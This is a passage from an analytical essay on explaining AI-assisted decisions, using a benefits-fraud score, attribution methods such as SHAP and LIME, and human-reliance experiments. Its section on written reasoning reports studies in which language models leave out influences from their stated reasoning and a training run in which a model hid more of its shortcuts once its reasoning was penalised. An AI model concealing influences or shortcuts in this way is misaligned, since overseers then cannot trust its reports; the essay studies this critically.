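The 57 letters are not necessarily all misleading, because a score can change a decision in several ways. It might make an officer look at the file again and notice that the landlord's signature is forged. The forgery then explains the refusal, and the officer would still refuse even if the score turned out to be a computer error. Another officer might have already noticed the missing agreement and been willing to overlook it, but taken it more seriously because of the score of 87. That officer's letter gives only part of the explanation. A third might have decided to refuse as soon as the score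 appeared, then looked for a reason to put in the letter, which makes the stated reason a rationalisation. If the agreement had been in the file, this officer would have cited another problem, such as a blurred bank statement.

The agency could give the 57 files to other officers, along with the written reasons but without the scores. If they refuse a claim, the stated reason is enough to support the decision on its own. If they would pay it, the agency could then test the reason by putting the score back and adding the missing agreement. Officers who now pay the claim were probably influenced by the missing agreement, while those who find a new fault were probably just following the score.

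But the agency first has to know which claims the 57 are. It can't tell from the letters, which may look the same as those for the other 40. A trial that hid the score for a random half of the flagged claims wouldn't identify them either, since it would show only that officers refuse 40% without the score and 97% with it. Nor would the trial establish how many outcomes the score changed. If the score also led officers to pay three claims they would otherwise have refused, it changed 63 outcomes, not 57. A refused claimant who knew all the figures in the example could work out only that there was a 59% chance (57 in 97) that the score had changed the outcome.

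If the rules let officers refuse incomplete claims, the missing agreement might still *justify* every refusal, but that depends on how officers treat claimants who weren't flagged. If they routinely pay unflagged claimants who haven't sent a tenancy agreement, the rule they are following is to refuse claimants who have both a missing agreement and a high score. A claimant needs to know about the score to dispute that rule, and the agency can't defend it without saying why a high score should turn a missing document into a reason for refusal.

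None of this shows that the score did harm. If 50 of the 57 claims were fraudulent, the score greatly improved the officers' decisions, and anyone who cares only about results should welcome it. But the letters would still misdescribe how the agency reached those decisions.

### Buijsman's proposal

The agency could deal with this by making its model explainable, but Buijsman doubts that anyone can yet do so properly for the most complex models. He suggests changing how the model is used instead. He thinks the final decision has to be explainable, but the AI can stay opaque if a person can explain the decision without referring to the AI. He therefore recommends avoiding systems whose output has the same or nearly the same content as the decision, because they leave people merely checking outputs. He considers this a strong reason to look for other arrangements, but he doesn't rule out opaque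 AI in high-stakes work.

One of Buijsman's examples is a system that helps doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the further tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors can then explain their diagnosis using the test results, which they know how to read. He assumes that doctors also stay good at judging which tests a patient needs.

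Another comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In the trial he describes, one radiologist and one AI system examined each one independently, and the hospital recalled the patient for further tests if either flagged it. This saved a lot of work and made the screening more sensitive. The AI didn't influence the radiologist, and the final diagnosis didn't depend on it, so the hospital can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI. But when only the AI flags a patient, the hospital can't explain the recall without mentioning the AI, and nobody can tell her what looked suspicious.

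In Buijsman's third example, a health insurer uses AI to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough, and regularly checks that the system is still accurate. Employees assess the rest without help from the AI, on the understanding that these are complicated cases that need human attention. They pay a sizeable share of them. People whose claims are paid have no need to appeal, and anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the employee who rejected it.

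This looks like the best model for a benefits office, though it would need some changes. The insurer's employees see only claims that the AI didn't approve, so each referral acts as a crude score. The Department for Work and Pensions reduces this problem by mixing control cases in with the claims its model selects. Automatic approvals also matter more when the money is public. Taxpayers may object when a fraudulent claim is paid, even though the claimant won't, and on Lazar's view the agency owes its explanation mainly to taxpayers. Buijsman would justify the automatic approvals by the system's reliability, so the agency would have to publish enough about its checks for the public to judge how reliable the system is.

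Hiding the score also has a cost, because the officers would go back to refusing about 40 of the 100 flagged claims. If 50 of the other 57 were fraudulent, the agency would pay all 50. It might avoid some of that loss by using the model as the sepsis doctors use theirs, giving the officer a suggestion such as "ask the landlord to confirm when the tenancy began" instead of a score. If the landlord has never heard of the claimant, the officer has a reason for refusal that the claimant can understand and answer. If some frauds leave no evidence that an officer could find, the agency would catch fewer than it would with the score, but it would have been refusing those claims because of the score alone.

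### When the person's reasons aren't enough

Buijsman's proposal depends on people giving their real reasons. The benefits officers' letters show how easily they might not, and the same worry applies to people who work without AI. Buijsman answers that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to assess when they decide whether to agree. That is true of the forged signature, which anyone can check. It helps less with the missing tenancy agreement. A reviewer would find that the letter was accurate and that the rules permitted the refusal, but would never learn that the score was the deciding factor.

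*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) is more hopeful about written reasons. It warns that steady agreement with a model may be rubber-stamping and suggests that the best safeguard is probably to require people to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, though researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. The benefits officers, by contrast, had to give reasons for refusing a claim, which they could do without mentioning the score. If they had to say why they agreed with the score, they would have to mention it, and "I agree because the tenancy agreement is missing" would raise the question of whether they refuse everyone who hasn't sent one.

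A sincere officer can also give an incomplete explanation when a system has selected the pages they read. Suppose the model highlights three pages of a 60-page file. The officer reads them, finds two addresses for the same month and refuses the claim. The model gave no score, and the refusal letter honestly states the officer's reason. But page 41, which the model didn't highlight, is a note from a women's refuge explaining the move. The officer can explain why the highlighted pages led to a refusal, but not why page 41 played no part in it.

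*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses a setting in which an algorithm tells a person which information to use and the person makes the prediction. The most informative facts may differ from the facts that the person weighs much as the algorithm does, so the algorithm may have to choose between them. For example, it might give a doctor a less informative test result because doctors tend to misread the more informative one. That choice could be sensible, but the doctor didn't make it, and the doctor's explanation of the diagnosis won't reveal it.

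The sepsis system has this problem too. Doctors can explain a diagnosis by citing the tests they ran, but if the system never suggested the test that would have pointed to another disease, the explanation will look complete when it isn't. The problem is smaller if doctors also order their own tests. In the benefits office, officers could read the whole file in a random sample of cases, and the agency could see how often this changed the result. They could do this without understanding why the model picks the pages it does.

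Finally, using a tool is a choice, and somebody should have reasons for it. An office that tossed a coin to decide which claims to investigate could explain every refusal by the evidence its officers found, without mentioning the coin. A claimant who waited three weeks for a payment that the neighbours received at once could still reasonably ask why the office uses a coin. It might be a good answer that the office can't afford to check everyone and the coin spreads the checks fairly, but telling the claimant that the officer can explain the decision wouldn't answer the question. An agency that uses a fraud model to choose claims needs the same sort of reasons, and the manager who bought the model is better placed to give them than the officer who reads the file.

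### Knowing that a tool is fit for its purpose

Those reasons need not include an explanation of any particular output. Explaining the 87 means saying why the model gave this claimant that score. To know that the model is fit for its purpose, the agency needs different information, such as how many claims scored above 70 turn out to be fraudulent, whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and whether it still works on this year's claims.

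People can know that a tool works without knowing how, as doctors did with aspirin. Conversely, an agency that openly adds points for foreign surnames can explain every score, but its system is still unfit for use.

Whether a tool is fit also depends on what it is used for, as in London's pneumonia example. Suppose that 60 in every 100 claims with high scores are fraudulent, compared with 2 in every 100 other claims. The score might be an excellent way to choose which claims to check, but it would be a terrible basis for refusing claims without further evidence, because 40 in every 100 claimants with high scores are honest. An agency that had tested its model for choosing which claims to check could therefore know a great deal about it and still have no good reason to let it influence refusals.

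Buijsman says that people need to know a system's goals, how its designers turned those goals into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them. He thinks this information would let people protest against the use of a system that works against their interests, but would help them much less in challenging an individual decision.

So when a human can explain a decision, whether the AI must also be explainable depends on what the human's explanation leaves out. Suppose the officer refused the claim because of a forged signature, and would have done so whatever the score. The claimant can contest the forgery and has little need to know how the model works, though the agency should still be able to show that the model is a suitable way to choose which files officers examine. But if the officer refused because the score of 87 made a missing document look suspicious, the officer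 can't explain the refusal without the score. The agency then has to explain why this claimant scored 87, or stop showing the score to officers who decide whether to pay.

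## Technical tests: whether explanations are true to the system

An agency that has to explain a score of 87 needs to find out why its model gave that score. If the model is simple, people can inspect it to see why. Otherwise the agency has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate program or the model itself produces after the fact. Such an explanation can sound sensible and still be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Several popular kinds of explanation did badly when researchers tested them for faithfulness in 2025 and 2026.

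### How the explanations are made

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its model with a points rule. Every claimant starts with 30 risk points and gets 20 more for each late report of a change in circumstances and 15 more for each change of address. The rule flags anyone with 80 points or more. A claimant with two late reports and one change of address has

30 + (2 × 20) + 15 = 85 points

and gets a flag. To build a rule like this, developers choose a few inputs and have a program find the weights that best fit past cases. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, puts logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, among the models that a suitably trained person can understand directly. An explanation of the points rule can hardly be unfaithful, because the explanation is the rule.

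Feature attribution is meant for models too complicated to read. It gives each input a share of the credit for the score. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the claimant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Another, SHAP, starts from a typical score and fills in the claimant's real details one at a time, recording how far each moves the score. A detail's effect may depend on which others are already in place, so SHAP averages over the possible orders. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations of details, so many versions of SHAP try only a sample.

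The same score can have more than one correct attribution, depending on whom the claimant is compared with. Compared with someone who has a clean record and 30 points, the claimant has 55 extra points, 40 from late reports and 15 from the move. Compared with someone who has one late report and one move, the claimant has 20 extra points, all from the second late report and none from the move.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes the usual method for finding a counterfactual explanation, in which a program searches for an altered version of the claimant's file that gets a different result but is as similar as possible to the original. The search takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar. For the points rule, there are two obvious ways to define similarity.

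| Change to the file | Risk points | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | Yes |
| One late report fewer | 65 | No |
| No change of address | 70 | No |

The agency can truthfully write to the claimant that the rule wouldn't have flagged them if they had one fewer late report, or that it wouldn't have flagged them if they hadn't moved. A claimant who gets the first letter will probably conclude that they should have filled in their forms on time, while one who gets the second may well suspect that the agency penalises people for leaving violent homes. The claimant can't tell from either letter, or even from the complete formula, whether it is right to count changes of address at all.

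Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. Developers train or instruct many of them to write out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Because a model produces each piece of text based on the text so far, this reasoning can help produce the answer. But the steps may omit something that influenced the answer, and a model can write plausible steps towards an answer that something else in the prompt had already made likely.

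### When attributions disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and person often gave substantially different explanations of the same score, even when the model predicted with high confidence that the person was a bad credit risk. Part of this variation comes from sampling, which is sometimes avoidable. In another 2026 test, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees gave identical results in all ten runs.

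Different explanation methods also give conflicting results. In a test on credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten features in common but ranked features differently. Owning a home came first in LIME's ranking and eleventh in SHAP's. An applicant who asked for the main reason would get a different answer depending on which method the bank used.

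*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also argues that most such disagreements are unsurprising, because the methods compute different things. Under the points rule, for example, the change of address can count for 15 points or for nothing, depending on whom the agency compares the claimant with. So disagreement between methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, but a letter saying "your change of address contributed 15 points" is incomplete unless it adds "compared with a claimant who has a clean record".

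Disagreement between models is harder to explain away. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 20 datasets, between models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% the models had none of the three in common. Each explanation might be faithful to its own model. But if the agency could just as well have bought another model that flagged the claimant for a different reason, the explanation depends on the agency's choice of model as well as on the claimant's file.

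*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. Suppose that people who change address nearly always change landlord too. Half of the equally good models might rely mostly on addresses and the other half mostly on landlords. A ranking that matches each model will then change from model to model, while a fixed ranking will be wrong for half of them. In 68% of the 77 public datasets the paper examined, the most important feature was unstable. Allowing ties in the ranking avoids this problem. The agency could give the claimant the less satisfying but true explanation that moving house or changing landlord raised the score and that it can't separate the two.

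Some attributions are misleading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which a single feature determines the prediction, yet SHAP scores that feature zero and the irrelevant ones higher. Researchers built these small models to demonstrate the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how common it is in benefits offices. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in every setting of a benchmark where the right answers were known. An agency therefore has to test even the most reputable method on its own kind of model.

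### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose a bank refuses someone a £10,000 loan, and LIME indicates that asking for more would have improved her chances. That looks like a mistake, since larger loans are usually harder to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that even if she is right about larger loans, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, she can conclude only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. It might be right about her but wrong about similar people who ask for £12,000. Since nearly every model is wrong somewhere, the bank has little reason to change its decision. They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few details of a case that are enough to fix the result in nearby cases, whatever their other details.

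Freiesleben and his colleagues then ask what evidence *should* make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards. One kind is proof that it used wrong data. If the claimant with 85 points can show that one of the late reports arrived on time, the correct score is 65 and the organisation should remove the flag. Another is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as a note from a women's refuge explaining the move.

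The remaining kind comes from the arbitrary choice among equally good models that worries Lazar. Suppose the agency's procedure could have produced any of 100 equally good models, 70 of which flag the claimant. If the claimant should be flagged, 30 of the models are wrong, and if not, 70 are. Either way, an agency that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of getting this claimant wrong. The claimant can't learn from that figure whether the agency made a mistake, but it is a good reason for an officer to look at the claim again.

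A claimant can use all this evidence without understanding the model. They need a list of the data it used, a way to rerun it with corrected data, and a report of how many comparable models disagree with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* likewise describes ordinary counterfactuals as an inefficient way to find errors in data, and proposes letting people test a limited number of their own. For example, if the agency's letter mentions only the change of address, the claimant has little reason to check the dates of the late reports.

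Explanations could still help a challenger despite these theorems, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to an organisation's standards. For example, a faithful attribution could help a charity object to counting changes of address at all, even if every flag is correct by the agency's standards.

### What written reasoning leaves out

To test a model's written reasoning, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. In the cases where the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In a 2025 test of this kind, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

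Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 publicly released models that anyone can run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the average was 53.9%. A model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained it, so a buyer who cares about honest reasoning can choose a model on that basis.

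Young also searched for words that signal an admission and found them in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they gave to users. He suspects that models suppress the admission. Another possible explanation is that answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, an official who sees only the answer will miss most of the admissions. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

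In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to deciding a benefits claim than multiple-choice questions with planted hints are. They had seven language models decide whom to interview for a job, approve for a loan or admit to a university. Another model suggested features of the applications that might matter, and the researchers made pairs of applications that differed in one such feature. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it changed decisions more in one direction than the other and the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

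Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Five of the seven models favoured women for job interviews, but their reasoning did not mention this. Most of the effects in hiring were between three and five percentage points.

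To test their method, Arcuschin and his colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases, and it detected the bias in 34. But changing a name may change more than the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, an unmentioned factor isn't always improper, and all seven models date from 2025. Still, this is the most relevant evidence for anyone who would let a recruiter rely on a model's stated reasons. Like the benefits officers' 57 letters, each set of reasons looks acceptable by itself, and the bias shows only when two nearly identical applicants are compared.

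*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes the steps of a model's written reasoning one at a time to test whether the answer depends on them. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". That may be too harsh, since an unnecessary step can still be true. One of the two tasks was also to judge whether text is positive or negative, which takes hardly any reasoning. Some models trained specifically to reason did depend on their steps. Written reasoning is probably more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without it.

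Researchers could in principle avoid these problems by looking inside the model, and they can now find and alter some of what is there. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to compare a model's reasoning with the computation behind it by putting that computation into words. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the rates at which language models would interview candidates differed by up to 12% between races or sexes, and that the models' written reasoning didn't reveal this. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between text about one group and text about the other, then moved the activity for every candidate to the midpoint. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test. But Karvonen and Marks knew they were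 looking for race and sex. Removing a known influence is much easier than listing everything that led to one refusal, and an agency that rents a model from a vendor may not have access to its internal activity.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

The faults described so far are accidental, but an organisation could also exploit them. The simplest way is to choose which true explanation to give. An agency worried about how domestic violence charities would react could always send the letter about late reports and never the one about changes of address. Every letter would be true, but nobody reading them would learn that changes of address also count.

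An agency could also run SHAP several times and keep the result it likes best, or change the format in which it records the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) turned one numerical input into bands, much as a form might ask for an age group instead of an age. For up to 94% of people, the SHAP values changed a lot although the predicted outcome stayed the same. But the inputs' order of importance barely changed, so changing the format would be more useful for understating an input's influence than for hiding it.

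With language models, the danger is that developers reward the explanations they want to see. Google accidentally did something like this in a small training run described in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end, words related to cheating had become 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Cheng (2026), who quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's can.

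The run wasn't part of any product, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. But a vendor could train a hiring model on recruiters' ratings of its explanations. Recruiters would rate "I preferred her because of her name" poorly, and the model may learn to stop writing it without learning to ignore names.

To rule out this kind of selection, an agency could commit in advance to one method, one comparison group and one rule for choosing counterfactuals, and let auditors rerun the explanations. For language models, it would have to test paired applications, as Arcuschin and his colleagues did, because rereading the model's reasoning wouldn't help.

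### "Regulatory fiction"

Górski, of the University of Warsaw, argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with transparency law but the applicant learns nothing useful. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. Or it might say that income usually carries half the weight, even though credit history was decisive for this applicant. He thinks even the source code and training data wouldn't give the applicant anything to act on. His argument rests on legal analysis, other people's studies and his own experience of building such systems, so it doesn't measure how often lenders do this.

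Górski's argument and the theorems of Freiesleben and his colleagues raise separate problems, although the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) presents them as parts of one uncomfortable picture. Górski mainly worries that applicants can't use the explanation, while the theorems apply even to an applicant who understands it perfectly. The disagreement between attribution methods raises a third problem, that the explanation may not be true. Clearer writing would help only with the problem Górski raises.

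Górski's remedy is to require what he calls justifiable AI. The lender would have to set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision. It would also have to say how the score fits into its procedure, but not explain the model's inner workings. He compares the lender to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge doesn't have to explain their own brain activity, but can't simply write that the expert decided the case.

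The comparison suits advisory systems well, except that litigants can cross-examine an expert but not, as Stewart points out, a model. Górski's standard would stop a bank from using its model as an excuse, but like other standards based on justification, it also needs a rule that the stated reasons be the ones the bank acted on.

### If no faithful explanation is available

If the agency can't find out why its opaque model gave this claimant a score of 87, one possible conclusion is that it must not use the model. Robbins's advice to avoid opaque models where interpretability is a requirement supports this conclusion, and so does Vredenburgh's view of entitlements. It is most convincing when a readable model would do nearly as well, because the agency could have chosen that model and been able to explain its scores. If the readable model is worse, London's objection applies to benefits as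 well as to medicine. If it would wrongly flag 600 honest people a year and the opaque one 400, then 200 more people a year would be wrongly flagged so that everyone could have an explanation, and some of them might reasonably prefer the opaque model.

One might conclude instead that the requirement lapses, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) come close to this view in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting people's agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine-made explanations for the public serve only the last purpose well, which makes them a tool for manipulation, and that a right to such explanations may sometimes do more harm than good.

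They argue mainly that having to give reasons improves decisions by putting pressure on a human being, and that a machine feels no such pressure. But the officer who reads an advisory score is a human being. If the argument works, the agency doesn't have to explain the model, though the officer still has to give reasons. An organisation that chose a model it can't explain also has a weak excuse for not explaining it.

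The third conclusion is that the requirement should apply to the whole decision system and was never about the inside of the model. Górski and Lazar both support this conclusion in different ways, and it fits the technical evidence best. The agency can supply most of what Lazar asks for from its records and tests, without relying on SHAP or on a model's self-explanations. This conclusion also leaves room for better explanations wherever the agency can show that they are faithful.

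Under such a requirement, the agency might send the claimant a letter saying that a model flagged the claim, that about 40 in every 100 people it flags are honest, and that an officer then refused the claim because the landlord had never heard of the claimant. The agency would enclose the records the model used and offer to rerun the model if any were wrong. The letter wouldn't explain why the score was 87, and it would be honest only if the landlord's answer was the officer's real reason for refusing.

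## Experiments: whether explanations help people use advice well

Suppose the agency finds a faithful explanation of the score of 87 and shows it to the officer. Many people who want AI advice to be explainable think officers need such an explanation to exercise any judgment at all. They argue that an officer who can't see why a system rated a claim as risky can only follow the score or ignore it. If they are right, people should be better at telling good advice from bad when it comes with an explanation.

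Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people use AI advice well. In most of them, explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The clearest exceptions are experiments in which the explanations let people check an answer quickly.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

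Agreement with the AI doesn't show that its advice had any influence, so Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer alone, then showed them the advice and let them change their answers. The two rates that matter are how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. An aid that only made people more trusting would raise the first rate and lower the second.

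For example, suppose an officer working alone gets 70 claims in 100 right, and the AI gets 80 right. In 20 claims the officer is wrong and the AI is right, and the officer switches in 12 of them (60%). In 10 claims the officer is right and the AI is wrong, and the officer holds out in 7 (70%). If nothing changes in the other claims, the officer ends up with

70 + 12 − 3 = 79 right.

That is nine more than before but one fewer than the AI gets alone. The officer therefore narrowly fails the strict standard set by Schemmer and colleagues, which counts reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

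In their own experiment, 199 online volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews on which its advice was right exactly half the time. Volunteers who saw only the advice went from 55.5% correct to 53.9%. Buijsman cites this as a case of people wasting the advice of a much more accurate system. But anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 50%, so the volunteers had good reason not to rely on it.

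Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI, highlighted by the attribution method LIME. Their score rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. They switched to correct advice more often than the first group but were no better at resisting wrong advice, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

### Doctors and language models

Newer experiments use language models, which can produce fluent explanations or cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with the system's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They would have reached about 87.5% by accepting all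 of the system's answers.

The physicians also rated whether each passage supported the system's answer. If they thought at least one did, they were much more likely to switch to a right answer, but also much more likely to abandon their own right answer for a wrong one. They resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when no passage seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support a diagnosis without establishing it.

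These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good-looking citations at random. A doctor who already half believes an answer may judge its sources more favorably. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations did more good than harm.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared explanation formats in a randomized experiment. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher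 than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

This is the best recent result for explanation, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, at 80% instead of 75%. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. In cases where the versions of the advice were all correct or all incorrect, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the bare-diagnosis group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

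The researchers' figures on wrong diagnoses don't support their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or none. When they saw a ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the list showed four alternatives.

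The same pattern appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations in ordinary language made people follow right advice somewhat more often, but they overrode wrong advice about as often as they did without explanations.

| Experiment | Comparison | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | No explanation → highlighted words | 29.6% → 38.9% | 71.9% → 69.5% |
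| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No explanation → explanation in prose | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | No citation seemed supportive → at least one did | 34.0% → 76.9% | 92.0% → 34.8% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the first and third count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. But in each row, the gain is in following correct advice. The small falls in the first two rows could be due to chance.

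Two other experiments found no gain in accuracy from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence went up. The reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

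*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

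The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI by itself. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. The people identifying birds saw the AI's answer and sometimes a note on how well it did with that type of picture, but no explanation of its reasoning. People who are good at a task may well be able to tell when to overrule an AI without knowing how it works.

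### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations often fail because using them to check advice can take about as much work as doing the task. People who receive advice can accept it, do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the advice. If checking saves them no effort, many will just accept the advice.

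In five studies, 731 online volunteers had to find the true exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path to it, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium-sized mazes, the path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and very tedious to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right.

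The path helped only when it was easy to follow. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, left, up") was no better than no explanation. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A model of recruiters by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, makes the trade-off exact. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to a recruiter, and suppose that investigating a candidate costs C and guarantees a correct decision. After seeing the AI's prediction, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability P. Going along with the prediction is then right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Investigating is worth 1 − C, so it pays only if

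C < P < 1 − C.

If checking a candidate takes 0.2 units of effort, the recruiter checks those whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and follows the AI's recommendation on the rest. Dell'Acqua didn't study explanations, but the model implies that a useful one would have to make checking easier. If it cut the effort to 0.05, the recruiter would check everyone between 5% and 95%.

A more accurate AI gives recruiters less reason to examine a résumé themselves, because it leaves them less uncertain about the candidate. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematics. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each résumé and made worse assessments than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

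Buijsman describes two more results in favour of explanation. In a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, explanations designed to make checking easier reduced over-reliance and improved performance, as they had in the mazes. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so when it began to make more mistakes. This is a danger for a benefits agency, whose fraud model may get worse as fraudsters change their methods.

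The officer can read "changes of address added 15 points" in two seconds, but can't use it to find out whether this claimant is a fraud. If the screen instead shows "The tenancy agreement starts two months before the landlord bought the flat", the officer can check two documents to find out whether that is true.

The second message doesn't have to describe how the model produced its score. The maze studies had no real model to describe, since the researchers simulated the AI and generated the paths themselves. An unbroken path to the exit proves the answer right no matter how anyone found it, so it justifies accepting the answer more than it explains where the answer came from. The studies therefore support giving officials reasons they can check, which an agency could do with an opaque model. They don't show that officials need to understand the model.

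Citations are also meant to be checkable, but they misled the physicians. A physician can quickly see that a passage is about the right disease, but needs much longer to establish that it proves the answer. The physicians could have read every passage closely, but then they would have been doing much of the research themselves.

### Other ways to help people judge advice

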